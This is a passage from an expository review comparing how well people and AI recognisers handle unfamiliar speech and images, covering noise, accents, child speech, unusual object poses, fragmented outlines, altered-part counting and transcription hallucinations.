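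Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average across those 13 sets. The two systems would have looked equally good on LibriSpeech alone. The table also shows that much remained to be done, since a meeting transcript with a WER of 36% is barely usable.

More data helped less and less in English. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized version of Whisper on fractions of the collection and averaged its WER over 12 English test sets. The average was 30.5% with about 3,400 hours of audio, 10.9% with 54,000 hours and 9.9% with the full 680,000 hours. They suggest that Whisper may have been approaching human accuracy, beyond which little improvement is possible, or that the model may have been too small and too briefly trained to make use of so much audio. Recognisers have improved since, which favours the second explanation. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic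 speech recognition system* (2026) puts the best current systems at about 4.4% across a standard range of test sets, with around 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech.

Radford and colleagues plotted Whisper's error rate on LibriSpeech against its error rate on other speech datasets, and did the same for one human listener. The best versions of Whisper roughly matched the listener on both. This comparison with a single person is the main support for their claim that Whisper approaches human robustness.

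For the second comparison, the researchers sent 25 recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings, to five professional transcription services. Four relied entirely on people, and their WER was lower than Whisper's by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance and beat Whisper by 1.15 points. Whisper therefore nearly matched paid professionals on long, varied recordings, a much tougher standard than Baidu's crowd workers.

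### Listening tests in noise

Neither comparison shows what happens as listening gets harder. Radford and colleagues added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and found that Whisper overtook 14 other recognisers in pub noise at signal-to-noise ratios below 10 decibels. They did not play the noisy recordings to people.

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared how well native speakers of British English and small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper recognise speech. The speakers in the recordings either wore a cotton face mask or did not. Patman and Chodroff also added noise at several strengths, using either speech-shaped noise, a steady hiss with the same balance of low and high frequencies as a voice, or pub noise, a natural mixture of chatter and clatter.

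People generally did better than the systems, except for Whisper large-v3, then OpenAI's newest large version. It did significantly better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the two were level. According to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, the sentences came without context, and each word gave little help in predicting the next. In Lippmann's comparison using nonsense sentences in the 1990s, people beat machines because they heard the sounds better, but by 2024 at least one machine could beat people even when context gave little help.

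Pub noise is the more realistic of the two noises, and the only one in which the machine had no lead. It is not certain why. Pub noise rises and falls, unlike a steady hiss, so people may catch words in the quieter moments. It also contains other voices, which a recogniser has to leave out of its transcript.

Machines can also match human listeners on foreign-accented speech. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) tested four recognisers on English spoken by non-native speakers and found that only Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners. However, *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a study of Arabic speech in noise that reviews the earlier comparisons, notes that Whisper reached human accuracy only when the noise was fairly weak.

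These results concern the largest versions of one family of models, and a smaller version running on a phone may do much worse. The models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and De Oliveira and colleagues found that more recent recognisers outperform listeners on noisy recordings, which suggests that the lead has lasted.

### Giving a recogniser a hearing test

Word error rate (WER) is an awkward scale for comparing listeners in noise because everyone scores near zero when the noise is weak and fails when it is strong. Audiologists face the same problem with patients, so they measure how much noise a person can tolerate.

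QuickSIN is a short clinical test of how well people understand speech in noise. The patient repeats sentences as background voices get louder relative to the speaker, and the score measures how much higher a signal-to-noise ratio the patient needs than someone with normal hearing. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* summarises a study that used this test on modern recognisers trained on millions of hours of audio. Their results ranged from normal hearing to mild impairment, the level of someone who manages in quiet but struggles in a restaurant. The recognisers in the normal range have caught up with people in a fairly strong sense, because clinicians use the same scale to decide who hears well.

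Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, used a related measure, the speech reception threshold, which is the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half the words. A lower threshold means better hearing, because the listener can cope with more noise. At 0 decibels speech and noise are equally powerful, and at −7 decibels the noise is about five times as powerful as the speech. Near the threshold, a difference of a few decibels can determine whether a listener follows most of a sentence or catches only a word or two.

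Another study tested several sizes of Whisper on the kind of sentences used to diagnose hearing loss. On American English sentences with hard-to-predict words and no echo, the largest model scored as mildly hearing-impaired. This result is less favourable than Patman and Chodroff's, but the two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different sentences, listeners and noise. Together they place Whisper around the human level in English, but not clearly above it.

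Switching to German raised the model's threshold by 4.9 decibels, so the speech had to be about three times as powerful, relative to the noise, before the model got half the words. From the size of this language effect, Hoffner and colleagues estimate that the same model could beat people with normal hearing in American English if there were no echo. That calculated result is hard to reconcile with the mild impairment they measured directly. The German penalty is easier to interpret, because Germans don't hear German less well than Americans hear English, so the difference comes from the machine.

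Training data is the likely cause. About 117,000 of Whisper's 680,000 hours are recordings in 96 languages other than English with transcripts in the same language. Radford and colleagues found that a language's WER halves for every sixteenfold increase in its training audio, and that the amount of audio accounts for most of the differences between languages. German is one of the better-represented languages on the internet, so if the model does five decibels worse in German, its parity with humans in English is weak evidence of parity in Telugu or Welsh.

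The gap was widest when Hoffner and colleagues simulated German speech in different rooms, with echoes and with noise coming from a particular place. The model trailed listeners by at least 5.9 decibels, which means the speech had to be about four times as powerful for the machine as for a person. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* reports another experiment, in which echo alone added between 2 and 16 percentage points to Whisper's word error rate, depending on the size of the model.

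Some of this gap may have little to do with generalisation. People can use differences between the sounds reaching each ear to separate a talker from a noise on the other side of the room. Whisper lacks this information because it works from a single audio channel. A fairer comparison might block one of the listener's ears or give the machine a second microphone. Whatever its cause, though, the gap still affects someone dictating to a device across a kitchen, and most everyday listening takes place in rooms.

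### Children, older people and Flemish speakers

Speech can differ from the training data because of the speaker, as well as because of noise and echo. Recognisers do worse on children, older people and speakers with regional accents than on typical adults. People may also find these speakers harder to understand, so this alone doesn't show that machines generalise worse than people do. Testing that requires human transcriptions of the same recordings.

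In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (2026), Huisman, Popa and colleagues had native Dutch listeners and several recognisers transcribe speech from Dutch children, older Dutch adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. Overall, the recognisers performed about as well as the listeners, and in a few cases better. The best recogniser was Google Telephony, a commercial system designed for phone calls.

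Huisman (2026) tested 20 adults for *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, a bachelor's thesis from the same laboratory in Delft. They sat in a quiet room with headphones and typed what they heard in 40 short utterances by children aged 7 to 11 who were talking to a machine. Each listener heard each clip once. The listeners' word error rate (WER) was 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for Google Telephony and 18.5% for a research model trained on about 690 hours of Dutch speech. The ten listeners who were parents or carers of a child did no better than the others, at 18.0% against 17.2%.

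Neither machine differed significantly from the human listeners, but with only 40 utterances, this is weak evidence that they performed equally well. Google's system made 27% fewer errors than the listeners, a difference that would matter to anyone using it, yet it was not statistically significant. The test could just as easily have missed a human lead of the same size. The safest reading is that any gap on this material is modest, in either direction.

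The research model is better evidence of generalisation than Google's system, even though it scored worse, because Google has not disclosed its system's training data. The research model was trained on a general collection of spoken Dutch, and the test recordings came from a later extension made to cover groups such as children and older people. The model also used features from a network trained on many other languages, and it came within a percentage point of native adults.

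Two related student projects in Delft also suggest that machines have caught up. Weng found in *Human vs AI* that listeners and machines did not differ significantly on the speech of Dutch people over 65. Popa found in *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech compared to AI-based ASR* that machines made fewer errors than Dutch listeners on Flemish. But the Flemish accent was a shift from what those listeners were used to as well, and people from Flanders would presumably have done better.

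The human score also depends on small choices in the experiment, such as how many times listeners can hear each clip. While planning the study, Huisman had one person transcribe the clips after a single hearing and then again with up to three hearings. The person's WER fell from 20.4% to 13.7%. Some of that drop must come from having already done the test once, but the full drop is larger than the gap between the listeners and Google's system. Huisman allowed one hearing in the study because people in conversation get only one, though a professional transcriber would replay the clip.

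The choice of recordings matters as much. Huisman kept only clips that were clearly audible, had at least five words and contained nothing but real Dutch words and fillers. These rules are reasonable for a listening test, but they remove some of the hardest speech. A few of the remaining clips had a large effect. Listeners got 81% of the words wrong in one nine-word sentence from a nine-year-old, and their second-worst sentence came from the same child. Dropping the nine-word sentence would lower the listeners' average error per sentence by about 1.6 points, which is half the gap between them and Google's more accurate system on that measure.

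Researchers compare recognisers with people on a small sample because volunteers tire after 40 sentences, although a recogniser can transcribe an entire collection overnight. To check how much the sample mattered, Huisman and colleagues also ran the recognisers on the full test sets, and the results differed enough to affect the conclusion about whether machines had matched people. Their finding of parity therefore holds for the sentences they chose, but may not hold for Dutch children, older adults and Flemish speakers in general. It also doesn't cover people whose speech is affected by illness or disability, whom typical training data represents even less well.

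## The case that people still recognise unfamiliar images better

Image models have caught up with people mostly on distortions that alter the surface of a picture. Noise and false colour change every pixel, but a chair still stands upright in a room and has four legs. Researchers who think people are still ahead regard this as the easy kind of novelty. They argue that models do much worse when the change is to the object, the viewpoint or a basic fact about the object, as in a picture of a fire engine from underneath or a dog with five legs. In experiments of this kind, people have outscored models by 30 to more than 90 percentage points. Some of those leads disappeared within two years, so the date of each result matters.

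### New photographs of ordinary things

Models can lose accuracy even on new photographs that are not unusual. Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the old ones.

Each point of improvement on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition had tuned the models to the old pictures, because the latest gains should then have mostly disappeared on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the models could not generalise to even this small change.

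Images that are harder for models are not always harder for people. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people on the 1,000 categories and tested them on the old and new photographs. The five people were about equally accurate on both sets, while every model lost accuracy on the new one. The best models of 2020 roughly matched the best person overall. But on the 590 categories that are objects rather than living things, people led the best model by about 4 percentage points on the old photographs and about 10 on the new ones.

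Part of the models' drop in accuracy comes from the scoring. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), about 48% of ImageNetV2's pictures fit more than one label, but the answer key lists only one for each. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to such pictures, which are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original set. But scoring can't explain the whole drop, because Shankar's team accepted any correct label and the models still did worse on ImageNetV2.

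*ObjectNet* (2019) tested recognition systems on photographs of ordinary objects in unusual places, positions and views. Photographs posted online tend to show things in their usual places and from familiar angles, so a model can learn to associate frying pans with stoves. To counter this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph objects at home, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The 50,000 photographs include chairs lying on their backs and kitchen tools on beds. Recognition systems of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on them than on ImageNet.

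Much of that drop has since disappeared. By 2023, ViT-22B scored only about 14 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, although the two tests cover different sets of categories. ObjectNet is good evidence that models once depended far too much on context and viewpoint, but it is weaker evidence that people are ahead now, because there is no human score for comparison.

### Unusual poses

Photographs from people's homes vary in lighting, clutter and much else, but *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2019) changed only the pose, by rendering computer models of 30 objects from arbitrary angles. Inception-v3, a standard network at the time, misclassified 97% of the poses, although it readily recognised the same objects in their usual positions. The study did not run the same test on people.

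Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested both people and networks in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They took computer models of 51 everyday objects, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a crib, and rendered each from 180 random angles on a plain background. They chose the test pictures using Noisy Student, the network that had beaten people by about 10 points in the 2021 distortion study. The final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that Noisy Student recognised and 45 rotated ones that it got wrong.

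Twenty-four people then chose between two names for each picture, the right one and a wrong one that Noisy Student had ranked highly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five other vision networks and several vision-language models took the same test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
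| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Average of five vision networks | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

People recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones when they could look as long as they liked, which in practice meant about two seconds. The vision networks' accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the objects were rotated, even though one of the networks, SWAG, had been trained on 3.6 billion images. The computer-generated look of the pictures doesn't explain the drop, because the same networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright.

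People's advantage depended on those two seconds. At 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the networks, which suggests that recognising an object in an unusual position, such as an upside-down lawnmower, takes some extra mental work. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the 2021 study found a smaller human advantage partly because it gave people only 200 milliseconds. They also point out that most of its distortions altered local texture, whereas turning an object changes the whole arrangement of its parts. The networks classified one picture of a stretcher, shown from an odd angle, as a matchstick, probably because the stretcher's thin legs look like matches. Most people got it right even at 40 milliseconds, since nothing else about the object is shaped like a match.

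The researchers picked almost half of the rotated pictures because a neural network had failed on them. This is a fair criticism, since it makes the test harder for networks, but it doesn't produce the gap between networks and people. On the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had recognised, the other five networks still averaged only 80%, while people scored nearly 100%.

Gemini's results are the more serious challenge to the claim that people do better. Both versions scored within about two points of people on the same pictures in the same year. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on more pictures of rotated objects, or that the training data included the test objects, which came from a public website. The second explanation seems less likely to account for the whole result, because the researchers rendered the objects at random angles themselves. Vision-language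 models also had an advantage over the plain networks, because they could compare the picture with both names before answering. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same advantage and did worse than the average plain network.

### Shape in three dimensions

A viewer can sometimes name a rotated object from one telltale detail, without working out its shape. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOCHI, a test that doesn't require naming. It contains over 2,000 sets of three pictures. Two pictures in each set show the same object from different viewpoints, and the third shows a different but often similar object. In most versions of the task, the viewer has to find the odd one out. Some objects are chairs or cars, and others are abstract computer-generated shapes that have no names. More than 500 people completed about 35,000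 trials.

The researchers rescaled every score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

People scored 78 and the best model, DINOv2-Giant, scored 44. When a set has three pictures, guessing is right a third of the time, so a score of 44 means the model found the odd one out in about 63% of sets. CLIP models averaged 29, and a third family, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, did no better than guessing.

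The models did worse than people even with extra help. For each set of pictures, the researchers trained a small classifier on similar sets to decide from the model's features whether two pictures showed the same object. People had only six practice trials. Making the models bigger also looked unpromising. DINOv2-Giant has 13 times as many parameters as DINOv2-Base and scored 12 points more. If that rate continued, a model would need more than a thousand times as many parameters as DINOv2-Giant to match people.

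Two years later, a network about the same size as DINOv2-Giant performed about as well as people. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested the network, VGGT, on pictures from the same benchmark. VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, the image model that forms VGGT's first stage, scored 28.5 on its own.

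The difference lies in the training. DINOv2 learned from unrelated single images. VGGT learned from groups of pictures of the same scene taken from different positions, and had to predict where each camera was and how far away each point in the picture was. It also had to give a confidence c for every distance it predicted. In simplified form, the loss for one pixel with prediction error e is

c · e − α log c,

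where α is a fixed number. A high c makes errors costlier, while the second term rewards confidence. The loss is lowest at c = α/e, so the network learns to be confident where its errors are small. When two pictures show the same object, VGGT can work out how they fit together and its confidence is high. When they show different objects, it can't. The researchers therefore ran all three possible pairs through the network and took the picture with the least confident pairings as the odd one out. They gave VGGT no training on the task itself.

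This is a success for the other side of the debate, and it makes predictions based on model size look naive. But the success is narrow, because VGGT estimates distances and camera positions and cannot identify the object as a chair.

### Objects in fragments

People can recognise a pan from a drawing with most of the outline erased. The brain joins the remaining pieces into a continuous edge, a process psychologists call contour integration. This helps in daily life, where a fence or a branch often hides part of the object behind it.

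For *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025), researchers in Lausanne tested 50 people and 1,038 models on recognising objects from fragmented outlines. They replaced the outlines of 48 everyday objects in 12 categories with separate fragments, at nine levels from 12% to 100% of the maximum number. The fragments were dots in one version and short line segments that followed the direction of the edge in the other. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, as in the 2021 distortion study.

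People were right about half the time when shown only 35% of the fragments, compared with about 8% for guessing. Most of the models barely did better than guessing. In the curves that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to their results, accuracy with all the fragments present was about 82% for people and about 15% for models. Further training on 120 fragmented pictures at each level raised the models' accuracy only to about 44%. The same models had little trouble with complete outlines or colour photographs.

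Training data mattered much more than the design of the network. A model's accuracy correlated at 0.81 with the number of images it was trained on, and models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Both people and models did better with line segments than with dots, and in models this advantage grew with the amount of training data. Lonnqvist and colleagues infer that models can learn contour integration from enough pictures, without connections designed for it. They suspect that models need so many because photographers choose clear views, so online pictures contain fewer half-hidden objects than people see every day.

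GPT-4o came close to human accuracy on the fragmented pictures with no extra training. It can't have memorised them, because the researchers had made the pictures themselves and had not yet published them. Its result suggests the human advantage on this task was already disappearing in 2024, when OpenAI released the model. *GestaltBench*, which tests the related skill of joining local cues into a whole, still found people ahead of vision-language models in 2026, so models may be weaker at the broader skill than at this task.

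### Animals with an extra leg

Other tests alter familiar objects so that the objects no longer match what a model has learned about them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a fifth leg to dogs and pumas and a third leg to birds. They made similar changes in six other areas, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra row to a Sudoku grid. They then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

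Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on altered pictures was 2.1% for animals and 17.1% across all seven areas. About three quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been right for the normal versions.

To find out whether the altered animals were hard to see, Vo and colleagues showed them to 78 people. Those who had two seconds to look counted correctly 93.8% of the time. That figure comes from only 16 people, who each saw five altered pictures, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 90 points. The researchers tested people only on the animals, so there is no human score for the logos, flags or grids.

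Later models improved unevenly. The table shows percentage accuracy on the altered pictures. Moondream-2B is a very small model whose developers trained it to point at objects and count them. The illusions have yes-or-no answers and include the original versions, so random guessing would score 50% on them.

| What the researchers altered | Mean of the five models | GPT-5 | Moondream-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
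| Animal legs | 2.1 | 4.8 | 74.4 |
| Brand logos | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Flags | 9.3 | 25.8 | 55.0 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.3 | 84.7 | 35.1 |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Optical illusions | 50.9 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.4 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| Average | 17.1 | 30.7 | 33.3 |

Bayes' rule helps to explain how a learned expectation can override what a picture shows. The relative probability of five legs and four, given a picture, is

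P(5 | picture) / P(4 | picture) = [P(picture | 5) / P(picture | 4)] × [P(5) / P(4)].

The last factor is what the viewer expects before looking. If one dog in 10,000 had five legs and the rest had four, the picture would have to fit "five" about 10,000 times better than "four" for five to be the more likely answer. A clear photograph easily provides that much evidence to someone who counts the legs, but it may not to someone who glances at it and recognises a dog. People make this mistake too. With only 0.2 seconds to look, they got half of the altered animals right and gave the normal number of legs 34% of the time. With two seconds, they gave the normal number 5% of the time.

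Vision-language models don't literally use this formula, but several experiments suggest that they give too much weight to the last factor. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the number of legs from the output of the models' vision component with 95% accuracy, so later stages failed to use information that was available. Removing the background from the altered pictures, which makes the familiar subject less obvious, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised it by less than two percentage points.

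### Altered pictures and 2026 models

In a larger test, newer models did better on altered pictures but stayed far behind people. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels or a unicorn with four horns. They kept most of the numbers small to make counting easy. Choosing from four possible answers, sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on the normal pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma 4, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures.

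When 25 people each saw an altered picture for a few seconds, their majority answer was correct 97.5% of the time. A majority vote hides individual mistakes. If each person were right 70% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The 97.5% figure therefore shows that the pictures are readable, but not how often a typical person reads them correctly. The two-second result from the leg-counting study is better evidence about individuals, and it was nearly as high.

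In more than three quarters of their mistakes on the altered pictures, the models gave the normal number of parts. They gave the normal number about two thirds of the time when a part was missing, as with a three-legged dog, compared with 22% to 36% of the time when a part had been added. Three-legged dogs exist, so this failure isn't confined to pictures that only an image generator could produce.

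Several remedies tried by Alzahrani and colleagues each helped a little. Warning the models that some pictures had unrealistic counts added 4.3 points. So did blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which again suggests that recognising the subject triggers the wrong answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the expectation comes from the picture, not the wording.

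The main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they probably understate what Claude Sonnet 5 can do. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning on for four of the open models, scores rose by 3.8 points on average. In the 2025 study, o3 and o4-mini could reason before answering and still got less than 1% of the animals right, although o3 skipped the reasoning more than a third of the time. Reasoning did help with chess pieces, where GPT-5 reached 85%. It would be surprising if reasoning alone lifted Sonnet 5 from 47.5% to the human level, but the published results don't rule it out. Anthropic and OpenAI have also since released newer models.

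*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar drop in counting for GPT-5, from 93.2% on original pictures to 15.1% on altered ones. On medical images its score fell from 60.8% to 31.5%, and about two thirds of its answers to the altered versions followed the usual expectation. On industrial images, however, it scored higher on the altered versions, 85.1% against 72.6%. Learned expectations don't always override what the image shows, but it is hard to predict from a model's ordinary score when they will.

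### How quickly the gaps have closed

One could argue that most of these human leads were temporary. When tested, Gemini nearly matched people on unusual poses, and GPT-4o nearly matched them on fragments. On three-dimensional shape, the best model score rose from 44 to 83 in two years. Models have improved somewhat even on the altered pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 0% with GPT-4.1 to 35.7% with GPT-5.2 on the altered game boards, and from 12.1% to 33.1% on the altered logos.

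The best argument that people still do better is that a different system closed each gap. GPT-4o was close to people on fragments but 14 points behind them on unusual poses. Gemini 1.5 could handle the poses, yet a year later Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the legs on every altered animal. The same person can handle all of these tasks, so nobody has to guess beforehand which kind of unfamiliar image will come up. A vision system in a car or a hospital needs that sort of reliability, and separate records by separate models don't provide it.

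The clearest remaining gap in the 2026 tests was in counting altered parts, but there is no obvious reason why it should be permanent. Moondream-2B and Molmo-72B can both mark objects by pointing. Moondream-2B got 74% of the altered animals right with a tiny fraction of the leading models' parameters, and Molmo-72B got 90% right when it used pointing. Both did badly on the altered logos, however, so learning to point at legs has not made them accurate on altered images in general.

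## The case that people still understand unfamiliar speech better

Most tests in which recognisers matched people used complete sentences spoken by one adult. Everyday speech also includes one-word answers, interruptions, several people talking at once, and children who stop halfway through a word. Researchers who think people are still ahead have shown that recognisers often do badly on such speech and sometimes transcribe words nobody spoke. Few of these studies played the same recordings to listeners, so how well people would do is much less certain.

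### Real speech in four languages

The broadest recent evidence comes from WildASR, a test that Tay and colleagues built from recordings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It covers three kinds of shift. The environmental tests use recordings altered to simulate echo, a distant microphone, a phone line, an overloaded microphone, or short gaps of noise between stretches of speech. The speaker tests use English and Chinese speech from children, older adults and people with various accents. The linguistic tests use utterances of fewer than six words, recordings cut off mid-sentence, and speech that mixes two languages.

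All the recordings began as real human speech, which makes a large difference to error rates. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate (WER) of 3.7% on a synthetic child's voice and 21.7% on real children saying the same things. The model could recognise the words, so the extra errors came from how real children speak.

Gemini 3 Pro, Google's newest model at the time, had an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read sentences in the four languages and 52.7% on short utterances. For the three Asian languages, the researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words. The table gives the English word error rate (WER) for all seven systems, in percent.

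| System | Accented adults | Older adults | Children | Short utterances | Cut-off recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0.7 | 18.2 | 73.9 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 1.8 | 25.1 | 64.4 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6 | 1.1 | 29.4 | 38.7 | 38.1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.1 | 0.2 | 21.7 | 39.8 | 12.2 |
| Scribe V1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 29.3 | 57.2 | 12.9 |
| Nova 2 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 27.4 | 43.2 | 13.5 |
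| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8 | 1.5 | 26.7 | 40.7 | 13.0 |

These systems had little trouble with older and accented speakers of English. But neither group is very unusual, because "older" here means 50 or over and the most common accents include Canadian and Australian. Children's speech was hard for every system, and the lowest error rate on it was 18.2%.

The results in Chinese were far worse. On regional varieties of Mandarin, six of the seven systems had error rates between 38% and 63%. Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 7.5%, probably because it had trained on more varied Chinese speech. Some of the errors in Chinese also depended on how the researchers worded the instruction to transcribe the audio, though wording made little difference in English. Across ten versions of the instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on Chinese children's speech had a standard deviation of 46 percentage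 points.

Changes to the environment raised error rates most on conversation. Gaps of noise raised the seven systems' average error rate on English conversation from 19.9% to 87.6%, although they removed no words. The same gaps raised the average on read English sentences only from 4.1% to 6.7%. On Japanese and Korean conversation with these gaps, the average reached about 140%, which is possible only if the systems added a lot of text.

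The systems behind these averages also differ widely. With a simulated distant microphone, Nova 2's error rate on read English rose from 6.0% to 71.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.6% to 6.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on these sentences did not exceed 8% under any of the five alterations. This agrees with the listening tests in which the best recognisers coped well with noise, and suggests that people's main advantage no longer lies in understanding clearly read speech that has been acoustically damaged.

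Error rates on short utterances can be misleading. Given a recording of "Yeah", one system returned an apology for being unable to listen to audio files, which counts as at least 16 errors for one spoken word. A few such replies could account for much of a system's error rate. They would inconvenience users, but they are weak evidence of how well the system recognises speech.

Tay and colleagues report that people had an average error rate of 4.7% on WildASR and conclude that the recordings are easy enough for people. This is the most important number in the comparison, but the paper describes the human test in only a few sentences. Independent annotators reviewed samples in random order, but the paper doesn't give the number of annotators or recordings, or a human score for each condition. If "reviewed" means that the annotators checked existing transcripts, their task was easier than the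 machines'.

The researchers had also thrown out recordings that people couldn't understand, which keeps the human error rate low. The 4.7% is also an average, so the rate could be much higher on the hardest material. In Huisman's test, Dutch adults did about as badly on children's speech as Gemini 3 Pro did on English-speaking children. WildASR is therefore good evidence that recognisers are unreliable on ordinary speech, but much weaker evidence of how much better people are.

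### Accents from 2021 to 2025

If larger recognisers trained on more data were learning to handle all speakers, the performance gap between standard and other accents should shrink over time. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2026) tested this on 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, using eight sets of English recordings that the systems' developers had not used for testing.

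For each set, they found the accent with the highest average error rate across all the systems. The gap for a system m is then

gap(m) = WER(m, hardest accent) − WER(m, standard accent),

where the standard is mainstream US English, or southern British English for the one set from Britain and Ireland. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers against southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers against Americans reading from *The Little Prince*.

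They then correlated each system's release date with its gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every release had a smaller gap than the one before. The gap showed a statistically significant decline on only two sets, the British and Irish recordings (−0.75) and one set of non-native speakers (−0.60). Even on the British and Irish set, the gap grew again over the last few releases, and the newest system's gap was back at the 9-point average.

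Metzger and colleagues attribute this to the way developers test their systems. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took any account of accent variety. A developer who makes a system worse for Americans will notice before releasing it, but may not notice that it has become worse for Ugandans. When a newer system did worse than an older one, errors rose more on average for the hardest accent than for the standard one on all eight sets, and the difference was significant on six. The largest increase, 65 points, was between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, on short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

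That example also shows a weakness of the study. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to replace Whisper in English. The 16 systems come from many teams with different aims, so the series doesn't follow the best recogniser available at each date, and someone who always used the best one might have seen steadier progress. The lack of a significant decline on six sets is weak evidence that nothing improved, because with only 16 systems a correlation must reach about −0.5 to be significant. The one set of unscripted speech has only a single recording in the standard accent, made by one of the authors.

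The study didn't test human listeners, who have accent gaps too. The crowd workers Baidu hired in 2015 had a 17-point gap between North American and Indian speakers, in the middle of the range that Metzger and colleagues found for machines. Persistent accent gaps in machines are a serious problem for the people affected, but they don't show that human listeners would do better.

### Text that nobody spoke

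A speech recogniser can make worse mistakes than a human listener even when it makes no more of them. When a recording stopped after "so Putin took the", one system in WildASR finished the sentence with a claim about Putin and the West. Fluent text in a transcript is called a hallucination when nobody spoke those words.

The cause lies in how many recognisers write. The part of Whisper that produces text, called the decoder, picks one word or piece of a word at a time. It bases each choice on the audio and on what it has already written:

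P(w₁, …, wₙ | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) · P(w₂ | w₁, audio) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, audio).

To do this well, the decoder has to learn which words tend to follow which, so it contains a language model. When speech is clear, the audio determines most of the words. When the sound is missing or unintelligible, the audio provides no evidence for one word over another, and each factor becomes roughly P(next word | earlier words). The decoder then continues the text with likely words, much as the vision models in the leg-counting test reported the usual four legs for a dog. It can also get stuck in a loop, because a phrase that has just appeared twice becomes a likely continuation.

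Older systems such as wav2vec 2.0 instead assign letters to each short slice of audio without using the text already produced. When the sound is bad, they tend to produce misspelled fragments, which are useless but let a reader see that something has gone wrong.

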